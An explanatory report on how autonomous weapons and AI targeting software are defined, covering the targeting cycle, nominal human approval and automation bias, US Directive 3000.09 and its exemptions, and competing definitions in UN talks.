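# Definitions of autonomous weapons and the problem of nominal human review

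## How a target is chosen and where people and software take part

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Some of these weapons are decades old. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, gives the examples of missiles that home in on radio signals and the close-in guns that most navies use to shoot down incoming missiles. Since the early 2010s, governments and campaigners, and more recently AI companies, have argued over which autonomous weapons to permit. Most of the rules they have written or proposed depend on whether a person still selects or approves the target.

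Another kind of military software, developed alongside these weapons, finds possible targets but does not fire on them. It searches video, radar and other intelligence and shows what it finds to a person, who decides whether to attack. The value of that decision depends a good deal on what happened beforehand, so this section starts with how armed forces ordinarily choose targets.

### Targeting as a process

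The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, issued in 2021, defines targeting as selecting and ranking targets and matching a response to each. This is broader than the usage in news reports, where "targeted" usually means "struck". A target is anything planners are considering for possible action, so a bridge can be a target for months without anyone firing at it. Targeting runs in a cycle of six phases: a commander sets objectives, staff develop and list targets, specialists match weapons to them, the commander approves the list and assigns forces, units plan and fly the missions, and analysts assess the results.

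For *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) attended targeting courses and exercises and spoke with more than fifty practitioners to find out how NATO's targeting cycle works in practice. Ekelhof found that selection is spread across the process rather than made at a single moment. Politicians approve broad sets of targets before the cycle starts, and selection continues through several phases. Intelligence staff, whom outsiders tend to regard as support, arguably do 85 to 90 percent of the work.

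Armed forces distinguish deliberate from dynamic targeting by how much time they have to plan. In deliberate targeting, staff know of the target early enough to include it in a plan. The US Air Force plans by daily orders, each covering 24 hours of flying and taking 72 to 96 hours to prepare, so about five orders are usually in progress at once. Deliberate targets can be mobile as well as fixed, because planners can schedule attacks on most things that move. Dynamic targeting covers targets outside the day's plan, either because they have just appeared or because planners knew about them but had not located them. Staff may have to complete the whole targeting sequence in minutes. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) adds that both categories include time-sensitive targets, which offer only a short window for attack and for which commanders may accept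 more risk.

The prescribed steps are the same in both. But the US Air Force acknowledges that haste leaves less time to consider things such as fuse settings and the direction of attack, which can raise the risk to civilians and friendly troops.

### One target from detection to assessment

Suppose a surveillance drone crosses the edge of a town and films a truck that seems to carry a rocket launcher. The truck is not a planned target, so US doctrine for dynamic targeting applies. It prescribes six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), which airmen call the kill chain.

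Detection used to depend on someone watching the video. In Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones recorded far more than analysts could view. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by an executive at the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Software now does the first search. In the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting platform, computer-vision models search live drone and satellite video, and a yellow box appears on the user's screen around anything they label as a potential target. People still decide where to point the sensors and which kinds of object matter.

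At this stage the box is a guess. To fix the target, staff must establish its location and identity. US doctrine divides identification into three levels: whether the thing is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of vehicle it is; and, when possible, what its crew intends to do. The evidence may be visual or electronic. Maven brings the sources together on one map, and US Central Command's version drew on 179 of them in 2024. Human analysts remain responsible for validating the labels, which CSIS says the software makes quick and straightforward. Sensors then track the truck. If they lose it, staff have to fix it again, and may have to find it again first.

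A reviewer can recognise a launcher by its appearance, but identifying a person as a target can depend on other data. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes software that marks a person as a potential target because data on their habits correlate with data on other suspects. A reviewer cannot check such a match by examining an image more closely.

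Nomination makes the identified object a candidate for attack. For a deliberate target, this is slow. Analysts study what the object does for the enemy, intelligence agencies vet the evidence, and staff validate the target by checking whether it still matters and whether attacking it would be lawful. They then enter it on the joint target list, the restricted list (targets that carry special limits) or the no-strike list, which normally includes hospitals and religious buildings. The eligible targets go to the commander in order of priority. Software can already nominate and rank candidates. Blanchard and Bruun observe that ranking influences people well before approval, because it affects which candidates they see and focus on.

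For the truck, officers in an air operations center do all of this in one step, together with the legal and collateral-damage checks. They check the target against the no-strike and restricted lists and the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when troops may use force. They estimate the harm to nearby civilians, with military lawyers advising. They also choose the weapon, partly with civilians in mind, since a smaller bomb may spare nearby houses. These tasks can make this the longest of the six steps.

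Software is now used in most of this process. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, lists collateral-damage estimates among the targeting tasks that AI tools now assist or perform. However it is made, such an estimate can be no more accurate than the information about who is in the buildings. Maven proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for the strike, and its users can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. One American start-up has advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions.

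Who approves the strike depends on the target. A commander may delegate approval of dynamic targets to the director of the operations center or to the chief of its combat operations division, but Tollast and colleagues note that some very sensitive decisions stay with ministers. If the estimate includes civilian casualties, someone with the authority to accept that risk must do so. In deliberate targeting, the commander approves all or part of a list, and authority to engage then passes to the aircrews. A single approval can therefore cover a great many targets, and a pilot may be carrying out a decision made several days earlier.

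Approving a target can be a very small act. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reported for the defence publisher Janes on conversations held in May 2026 with Palantir, the company behind Maven's software. Parts of the platform can be automated so that an operator approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on over a phone or tablet link. Palantir's UK defence lead, Polly Scully, said that a human remains in the loop and that the system can be automated as far as a military wants, within legal bounds.

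At weapon release, staff confirm that the truck is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator, who must receive and understand it. A Palantir representative gave Rozouvan an example in which the platform sent a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. Some weapons can carry out this stage themselves. Transformer's 2026 explainer *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes the Bumblebee, a drone used in Ukraine that can complete an attack alone, including the final strike, after a person selects the target.

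Assessment is the last step, and AI tools can help with it too. A first damage report normally follows within a day of the information becoming available, while a full study of the effect on the enemy's wider system can take weeks or months. When no one has images of the result, a commander may accept an estimate calculated from the weapon's known performance. The estimate gives the probable damage to whatever stood at the aim point, so it would be the same if the rocket launcher was really a crane.

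### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the human role in targeting come from debates about robots. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted unmanned weapons by how much a person has to do. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop acts by itself, while an operator watches and can override it. A weapon with a human out of the loop needs no human input.

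These labels describe how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself. The American Patriot air-defence missile system, for example, has a setting that switches it between a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself.

The Patriot also blurs the otherwise fairly clear line between an autonomous weapon and a decision-support system. Blanchard and Bruun describe a decision-support system as a computerised tool that provides information to help someone decide. It may filter and flag relevant information, forecast what the enemy will do, or recommend an action, such as attacking a particular target. It can be used while staff draw up target lists, during the mission, and in the assessment afterwards. An autonomous weapon operates only during the mission, where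 it applies a general decision that people made beforehand, typically a description of the kind of object to attack. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons.

Autonomous weapons and decision-support software differ in how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it. When decision-support software makes the same mistake, a person has to believe it and act on it before anyone is hurt. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) draws the same boundary. It accepts that software may supply information to a weapon, but does not consider the result an autonomous weapon system if there is a human decision-maker, so the distinction relies heavily on one person.

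### What the law asks of the person who approves

The law of war binds the people who use a weapon system. In a 2025 submission to the UN, the ICRC said that the system itself has no duty to comply with the law, and that those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful. The central text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but accepts its definition of a military objective as an accurate statement of customary law. Three duties apply to anyone approving a target.

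The principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives. They may not target civilians, or enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered or are too badly wounded to defend themselves. An object's status can change with its use. A family house is civilian, but it may become a lawful target if the enemy runs a command post from it. The approver has to be satisfied that the truck at the edge of town is a launcher and that it belongs to the enemy.

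Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage" that the attacker anticipates. The US Air Force gives the example of an armoured vehicle at a school. The vehicle is a military objective, but the commander must still weigh the harm to the children and the building against the advantage of destroying the vehicle. An attack can be lawful even when the commander knows that it will kill civilians. Software can estimate how many civilians will die, but the law gives no formula for weighing deaths against military advantage, so someone has to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

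Of these duties, the duty of precautions most resembles review. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, and must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimize incidental harm. The amount of checking required depends on the circumstances, because people are judged on the information reasonably available to them when they decided. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* gives the example of an infantryman clearing a trench, who can see and hear who is wounded, so the law requires more of him than of a helicopter crew overhead. A person approving targets on a screen is even farther away, and much of the information available to them is what the software displays.

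### Approving a target and being able to reject it

Suppose the truck in the earlier example is actually a crane. One officer has twenty minutes, the original video and a colleague who knows the town, while another has a few seconds, a yellow box and a long queue of further boxes. Both approve the strike. The log contains the same entry in each case, because both had a human in the loop.

Human Rights Watch (2013) noticed this problem early. Its briefing paper extended the term "fully autonomous weapons" to weapons that technically have a human on the loop but are supervised so little that the human is effectively out of the loop. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, can turn a human into a "passive approver". As US forces used AI to help pick targets in Iran, the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in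 the War on Iran* (2026) quoted the worry that approval could become "a mere formality".

A rule for these systems can require that a person approve each target, or that the person be in a position to catch a mistake. The first requirement is much easier to verify, but an armed force can meet it without meeting the second.

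## What US Directive 3000.09 counts as autonomous

US policy contains a version of both requirements. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sorts weapons by whether an operator selects the target. A separate paragraph requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The sorting rule is fairly exact, but the directive does not define the phrase about judgment.

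Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. According to Human Rights Watch, no other country had yet published such a detailed policy. The Department of Defense reissued it with changes on 25 January 2023. The directive covers the department's design, purchase, testing and use of weapons, so it does not bind the CIA. It also excludes mines, cyber capabilities, munitions that an operator guides by hand, and systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion matters a good deal for targeting software.

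### Who selects the target

The directive's glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets by itself once activated. A semi-autonomous system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous system that also lets an operator stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

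The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches these categories to the usual loop terms: semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, supervised ones a human on it, and the remaining autonomous weapons a human out of it. It also says the definitions depend on the operator's role and hardly at all on how advanced the technology is. A weapon from the 1990s can therefore be autonomous while a drone with the newest vision software is only semi-autonomous.

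Much therefore depends on the meaning of "select". The directive defines target selection as the "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". A specific group is a discrete set of potential targets, such as a particular formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class of target or a particular type, such as a model of tank, does not count. An officer who picks out the six tanks on the ridge road has therefore selected a target, but if the officer tells a weapon to attack any tank of that model, the weapon selects the target.

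The semi-autonomous category is broader than its name suggests. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritize the selected ones, decide when to fire and home in on the target, as long as the operator keeps control over "the decision to select individual targets and specific target groups for engagement". In the earlier truck example, the weapon could choose when to fire and steer itself to the target once an officer had tapped the yellow box. It would still count as semi-autonomous because the officer selected the target, no matter how briefly the officer considered the choice.

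### Four weapons under the 2023 text

When a ship's crew fires a homing missile at an enemy vessel over the horizon, the missile turns on its seeker near the end of its flight and steers towards whatever the seeker finds. No one checks that this is the intended target. Directive 3000.09 still treats the missile as semi-autonomous, provided that the crew selects the target before launch and follows procedures that "maximize the probability" that only that target is within the seeker's view when it turns on. If a ferry strayed into view and the missile hit it, the directive would call this an unintended engagement, but the missile would still count as semi-autonomous.

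A loitering munition is a small armed drone that can circle over an area before it dives on a target and explodes. If an operator selects a vehicle and the drone chases it, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous, even if the radio link fails during the chase. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites early versions of the American Switchblade 600 as an example, since they could keep pursuing a selected target after losing contact.

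Now suppose the operator sends the same drone into a valley to look for any tank of a certain model. A model is a type of target, so the operator has not selected a target in the directive's sense. The drone is therefore acting as an autonomous weapon, though its hardware may be identical on both missions. Israel's Harpy, which from the early 1990s could find and destroy radar emitters, is arguably an autonomous weapon too.

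The fourth case is an air-defence battery in automatic mode, such as a Patriot set to auto-fire. This is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system because the operator can still intervene. In manual mode, the same battery is a semi-autonomous weapon.

### Where selection becomes doubtful

The glossary uses the idea of identification for both the software and the operator. The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may identify potential targets, and the operator selects one by identifying it "for engagement". Finding a target therefore becomes selecting it only when somebody decides to attack it. The two steps are easy to tell apart on a screen, where the software draws a box around a potential target before the operator taps it. There may be no such gap inside a weapon in flight, and the political scientist Heather Roff has questioned whether a weapon that detects its target can really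 be separated from one that selects it. If a missile's seeker finds three ships and picks the one that best fits a stored description, it could be described as guiding itself to a target the crew had already chosen or as choosing among the three. Under the directive, the answer depends on the crew's earlier procedures. That seems reasonable if little has changed since launch, but less so if the ships have moved.

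Specific target groups raise a similar difficulty. A Just Security article describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The formation clearly qualifies as a group, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. An operator selected those tanks, but the drones would have to work out which tanks in the area had belonged to the formation, and that looks a lot like selecting. According to the article, such a search would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would answer for an unlawful strike. The directive limits how long and how far the drones may search, because it requires weapons to finish an engagement within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or get further input from the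 operator. It does not settle whether scattered tanks are still a group.

The directive's two main definitions use different tests. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets by itself, and semi-autonomous if its users *intend* it to engage only what an operator has selected, so some weapons meet both definitions. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises. Its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack. Just Security concludes that forces are using what could be an autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one, and that autonomy depends partly on a choice to let the weapon act.

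That is a defensible way to classify weapons, since a rule based on capability alone would include many systems that nobody uses autonomously. But an outsider can't tell a weapon's category by examining it. The Turkish Kargu-2 drone is one disputed case. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described its use in Libya, without a data link to an operator, against convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously. Its manufacturer disputes that and says that a human operator is meant to carry out precision strikes.

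### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The requirement for human judgment, in paragraph 1.2.a, applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons alike.

The directive's rule on human judgment neither requires a person to approve every attack nor bans autonomous weapons, though news reports have often described it in those ways. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment over the use of force means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander who sends the searching drone into the valley, knowing what it attacks and what is likely to be there, could satisfy the rule even if nobody ever looks at the tank it hits. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities policy when the department revised the text, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive "does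 not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," according to Breaking Defense.

US officials deliberately left the standard loose. A 2018 government white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no fixed level of judgment would suit every weapon, kind of warfare or function within a weapon. This reasoning has some merit, since a gun crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile cannot deliberate as long as planners deciding whether to strike a bridge. Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level is, or who decides. A flexible legal term like "reasonable" acquires a meaning as courts publish their decisions, but the Pentagon does not publish its decisions about particular weapons, so outsiders cannot learn in the same way what "appropriate" has come to mean.

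The 2023 revision did not change the central sentence. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, wrote in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that changing it would have been very significant, because the phrase had become the centrepiece of the US position on autonomous weapons at the UN. Some of the surrounding language became weaker. Testing and training once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, but now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons will work as expected. Human Rights Watch counted six uses of "sufficient confidence" in the new version and none in the old.

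The organisation also complained that the department had removed several references to "control". An official replied that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment, and that focusing on judgment was cleaner. The word remains in the condition for semi-autonomous weapons, arguably where it matters most. The revision is stricter in other places. The old text limited engagements only in time, while the new one also limits them geographically. Scharre takes this to mean that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in either respect. Horowitz called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense, and attributed the timing to a rule that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years.

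The directive comes closest to addressing the quality of human review in its requirements for the operator's display. For operators to make "informed and appropriate decisions", the display must be easy for a trained person to understand, distinguish the operator's actions from the system's, and report the system's status. Designers must also use technology and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain. These requirements are useful, but they mostly concern the machine. The directive sets no minimum time for looking at a target, no minimum evidence about it, and no standard for how often operators must catch a mistaken target in tests.

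### Senior review and its exemptions

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

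In the first round, the officials verify that the design allows for appropriate human judgment, keeps engagements within suitable limits of time and place, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. Lawyers must have completed a preliminary review. In the second round, the officials need evidence from testing, including a demonstration that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. They must also verify that the displays and training let people exercise judgment. An approved weapon must go through review again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or intended targets change substantially.

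The 2012 directive had three exemptions from this review, and the current one has four:

- semi-autonomous weapons, so long as they have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
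- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming.

The last three apply only to weapons directed at equipment, so an autonomous weapon that targets people needs the senior review unless the department waives it. The directive does not forbid such weapons.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. Scharre notes that putting a supervised autonomous weapon such as Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence combat system, on an uncrewed vessel previously required senior approval and no longer does. Scharre also notes that this exemption, oddly, lacks the limit to sudden or massed attacks that applies when there are people aboard. The department also loosened the rule for bases. The old directive required people to be with a supervised weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned, and the new one allows the weapon to defend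 a base from elsewhere over a network.

For the four weapons, the rules work out as follows.

| Weapon | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a chosen ship | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Loitering munition sent after a vehicle the operator picked | Semi-autonomous | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
| The same munition searching for a model of tank | Autonomous | Yes, before development and before fielding |
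| Air-defence battery in automatic mode, protecting a staffed base from missiles | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |

If the munition in the second row also has a mode for finding tanks on its own, the whole weapon needs review, even if crews use that mode only once a year. Developers could overlook this requirement. Scharre welcomed a related change that requires programme staff to document why a weapon is exempt. This in effect adds a step to the purchasing process and makes it less likely that a weapon will miss review because nobody considered whether it needed one.

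The first exemption also gives developers an incentive to add human approval, because they can avoid both rounds of senior approval by giving an operator the final decision on every target. The exemption applies whether the operator's review is careful or perfunctory. The ordinary tests, paragraph 1.2.a and the legal review still apply, but the three officials will not examine whether the operator has the time or information to make a real decision.

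Under paragraph 4.2, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if any of the reviewing officials requests it. The waiver does not cover the requirement for human judgment. Human Rights Watch still considers the waiver a serious loophole. A law passed for the 2026 fiscal year now requires the department to notify Congress when it grants a waiver.

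It is hard to establish how often the review takes place. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to go through it. The lack of reviews may have been consistent with the directive, since the exemptions cover most of the weapons US forces were known to use. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon. Congress now requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security found neither reports of US forces deploying fully autonomous weapons for attack nor an official statement that they don't.

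### The update ordered in 2026

In March 2026, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claimed that a January Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment. If so, the department dropped the sentence it had carefully preserved three years earlier.

Other documents make this unlikely, at least as a description of the directive. The Congressional Research Service updated its primer on 26 March, after the memo, but still described the requirement as in force and dated the latest revision to January 2023. By law, the defense secretary must notify the defense committees in Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, and the primer, which explains that law, mentions no change. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* gives a milder account of what appears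 to be the same order, which told the department to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to the article, the order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. The memo may well have signalled less enthusiasm for those restraints, but the evidence suggests the directive was still intact in the spring.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, then gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. Its general policy is to speed up the military's adoption of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", while testing systems rigorously and keeping commanders accountable. The memorandum contains no new definition of an autonomous weapon and no instruction to keep or drop the phrase about human judgment. It requires AI systems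 to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A system with a person on the loop could meet that standard, so it is weaker than a requirement that a person select each target.

A week later Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the deadline, warning that a hurried update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). His most distinctive argument was that if an American weapon killed civilians in a host country, that country might restrict US access to its bases or airspace. He added that an adversary could try to provoke such an accident by manipulating a poorly tested system. Gallego asked Hegseth to answer six questions by 26 June. One covered friendly fire caused by weapons or by the recommendations of decision-support software,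 although the directive excludes systems that are not weapons.

Others wanted the department to use the occasion to fix the definitions. Just Security asked for a clearer account of how narrowly an operator must define a specific target group, which would help with the case of the scattered tanks. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposed a larger change, extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects targets and directs other weapons to attack them. It argued that the existing test concerns who selects and engages targets, so applying it only to the munition makes little sense. The paper also called for the United States to experiment with autonomy sooner, so it did not propose the wider definition as a way to slow development.

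The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. No published update had been found by early December, so the 2023 glossary is the latest known public statement of what the US military counts as autonomous.

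## How states define autonomous weapons at the UN

According to Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, the most common definition of a lethal autonomous weapon comes from the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, which binds only the US military. Several governments have proposed their own definitions. The choice matters because a ban would cover only the weapons that fit its definition. States have been trying to agree on a definition in Geneva for more than a decade. They adopted a common description in September 2026, but in November they failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

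### The convention and its expert group

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or cannot be aimed at soldiers alone. Its rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols, and members can add new ones. Campaigners often cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states agreed before the weapons were widely used.

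Members of the convention first met informally to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014, and in 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts. Most of its speakers are diplomats. In 2023 the members asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group was therefore drafting the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

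The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, lists this among the most prominent criticisms of the expert group. One advantage of the rule is that anything the group adopts has the consent of the countries that build most of the weapons. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions negotiated those treaties outside the convention and got much stricter rules, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty.

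### Four definitions and one old drone

The ICRC has one of the broadest definitions, covering any weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After someone activates the weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a stored description. The user does not know exactly what it will hit, or when. The ICRC regards even mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

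The expert group's 2026 text is nearly as broad. It describes a combination of weapons and other components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The group calls this a characterisation because some members did not want to commit to a legal definition.

China's definition, from a 2018 working paper, has five conditions, and a weapon must meet all of them. It must carry enough force to kill. People must have no control over it during the entire task, and no means of stopping it once it has started. It must kill regardless of the circumstances and the target. It must also learn from its surroundings and extend its own abilities beyond what people expected. A weapon with an off switch therefore does not qualify, even if it chooses its own targets. In 2022 China proposed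 prohibiting weapons with these features as "unacceptable", while allowing autonomous weapons that people can suspend at any time.

In a 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, Britain's Ministry of Defence set a different kind of test, requiring an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". A commander could presumably tell such a machine to keep the enemy from crossing a river and let it work out how. The ministry called a machine that followed programmed rules "automated", even if it needed no operator. In 2018 a House of Lords committee found that the ministry's definition of autonomy clearly differed from those of most other governments.

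The Harpy, an Israeli radar-hunting drone from the early 1990s, shows the difference most clearly. Its crew launch it towards an area without anyone choosing a particular radar to attack. The drone circles there, searches for the kind of radar signal stored in its memory and dives on the source.

| Definition | Main test | Does the Harpy meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Selects and applies force without human intervention | Yes |
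| Expert group, 2026 | Can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | Almost certainly |
| China, 2018 | Has all five features at once | No, since it attacks only radars and does not learn |
| Britain, 2011 | Understands higher-level intent | No |

The Harpy comes closer to the Chinese definition than most weapons, since nobody controls it in flight, but it fails two of the five conditions. It is hard to name a weapon that meets all five, because an army would have little use for one that it could not stop and that attacked regardless of the target.

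A narrow definition lets a government oppose autonomous weapons while giving up almost nothing. China bought Harpys from Israel in the 1990s and could keep them under the ban it has proposed. British ministers did not have to cancel any programmes to assure Parliament that they had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons. That assurance may restrict Britain more now than it did in 2011, because a drone that plans its mission from a plain-English order comes much closer to meeting the British definition than anything available then.

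Defenders of narrow definitions reasonably worry that a treaty covering every ship's anti-missile gun would drive away the navies that rely on them. The ICRC's answer is to define autonomous weapons broadly but prohibit only some of them. In a working paper for the expert group's last session, the ICRC (2026) proposed banning those designed or used to target people directly, and restricting the others to "military objectives by nature". Tanks and military radars are military objectives by nature, so the Harpy, which attacks radars, would probably remain legal. A family house that the enemy has turned into a command post is a military objective only through its use, so an autonomous weapon could not attack it.

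### The fine print of the 2026 text

The expert group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained the characterisation before the group adopted it. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that only a system's capability matters and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's design purpose or primary function. On this reading, a Patriot battery in manual mode, which is semi-autonomous under the US directive, counts as an autonomous weapon because it could engage targets by itself. The UN characterisation therefore still covers a weapon with a human approver if the weapon can work without one.

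The text is narrower on targets. An earlier version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), already covered weapons for which an operator sets the target parameters. The final version adds a sentence about a "specific group of targets", which closely resembles the US directive's "specific target groups". In den Bosch said the phrase means a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A system that picks the objects to attack from a class of targets still meets the definition, but he implied that a system limited to a specific group can fall outside it. If so, the UN text has the same problem with scattered tanks as the US directive, because someone must still decide how long a formation remains the group that an officer identified.

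It is also unclear which equipment the characterisation covers. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines the phrase "operating together", which replaced a requirement that the components be "functionally integrated". Under the older wording, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The chair told delegations that the new phrase means the same, but Sari doubts this. Modern forces connect many sensors, computers and weapons in networks, and the sensor that finds a target may change from day to day, so it may be impossible to say in advance which combination is the weapon system. Equipment might then need the legal review that states must give new weapons just because it could contribute to an autonomous attack. Sari does not think such a broad scope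 is necessarily a flaw, but finds it unclear whether states intended it.

### Meaningful human control

The second long argument in Geneva has been over what role people must play in the use of these weapons. The British government had promised that weapons would always remain under human control. In 2013 Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that requires legal reviews of new weapons, asked the government what kind of control it meant and proposed "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Many states and campaigners adopted the phrase once the Geneva talks began.

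Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out the reasoning behind "meaningful human control" in a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36. They began from the premises that a machine applying force without any human control is unacceptable, and that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, without clear awareness of the situation, is not really in control. They said meaningful control requires predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user about the target area and the weapon, time for a person to judge and intervene, and someone to hold accountable afterwards. From early on, then, the phrase was a response to nominal review as well as to weapons with no human involvement.

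The United States preferred its own standard of appropriate human judgment. American diplomats argued that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgment by reflexively approving the strikes it recommended. Conversely, a commander might exercise judgment in firing a homing missile that nobody can control after launch. Both camps therefore objected to having a person merely press a button on a computer's advice, and each thought the other's term failed to rule this out. They differed more over when a human must decide. Article 36 wanted human control over each attack, whereas a decision made when a commander deploys the weapon can satisfy the American standard.

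The group's draft of December 2025 combined the two vocabularies: "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. The word "meaningful" appears nowhere in it. GGE on LAWS gave the phrase some content through a list of measures that states "should" take:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations;
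- limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate the effects;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission;
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself.

Most of these measures limit the weapon and do not address how carefully a person reviews an attack. They are still useful, because an officer can judge an attack more easily if the weapon will search one valley for an hour than if it will search a province for a week. Another clause called on states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", but the draft did not specify how a state would show that it had done so.

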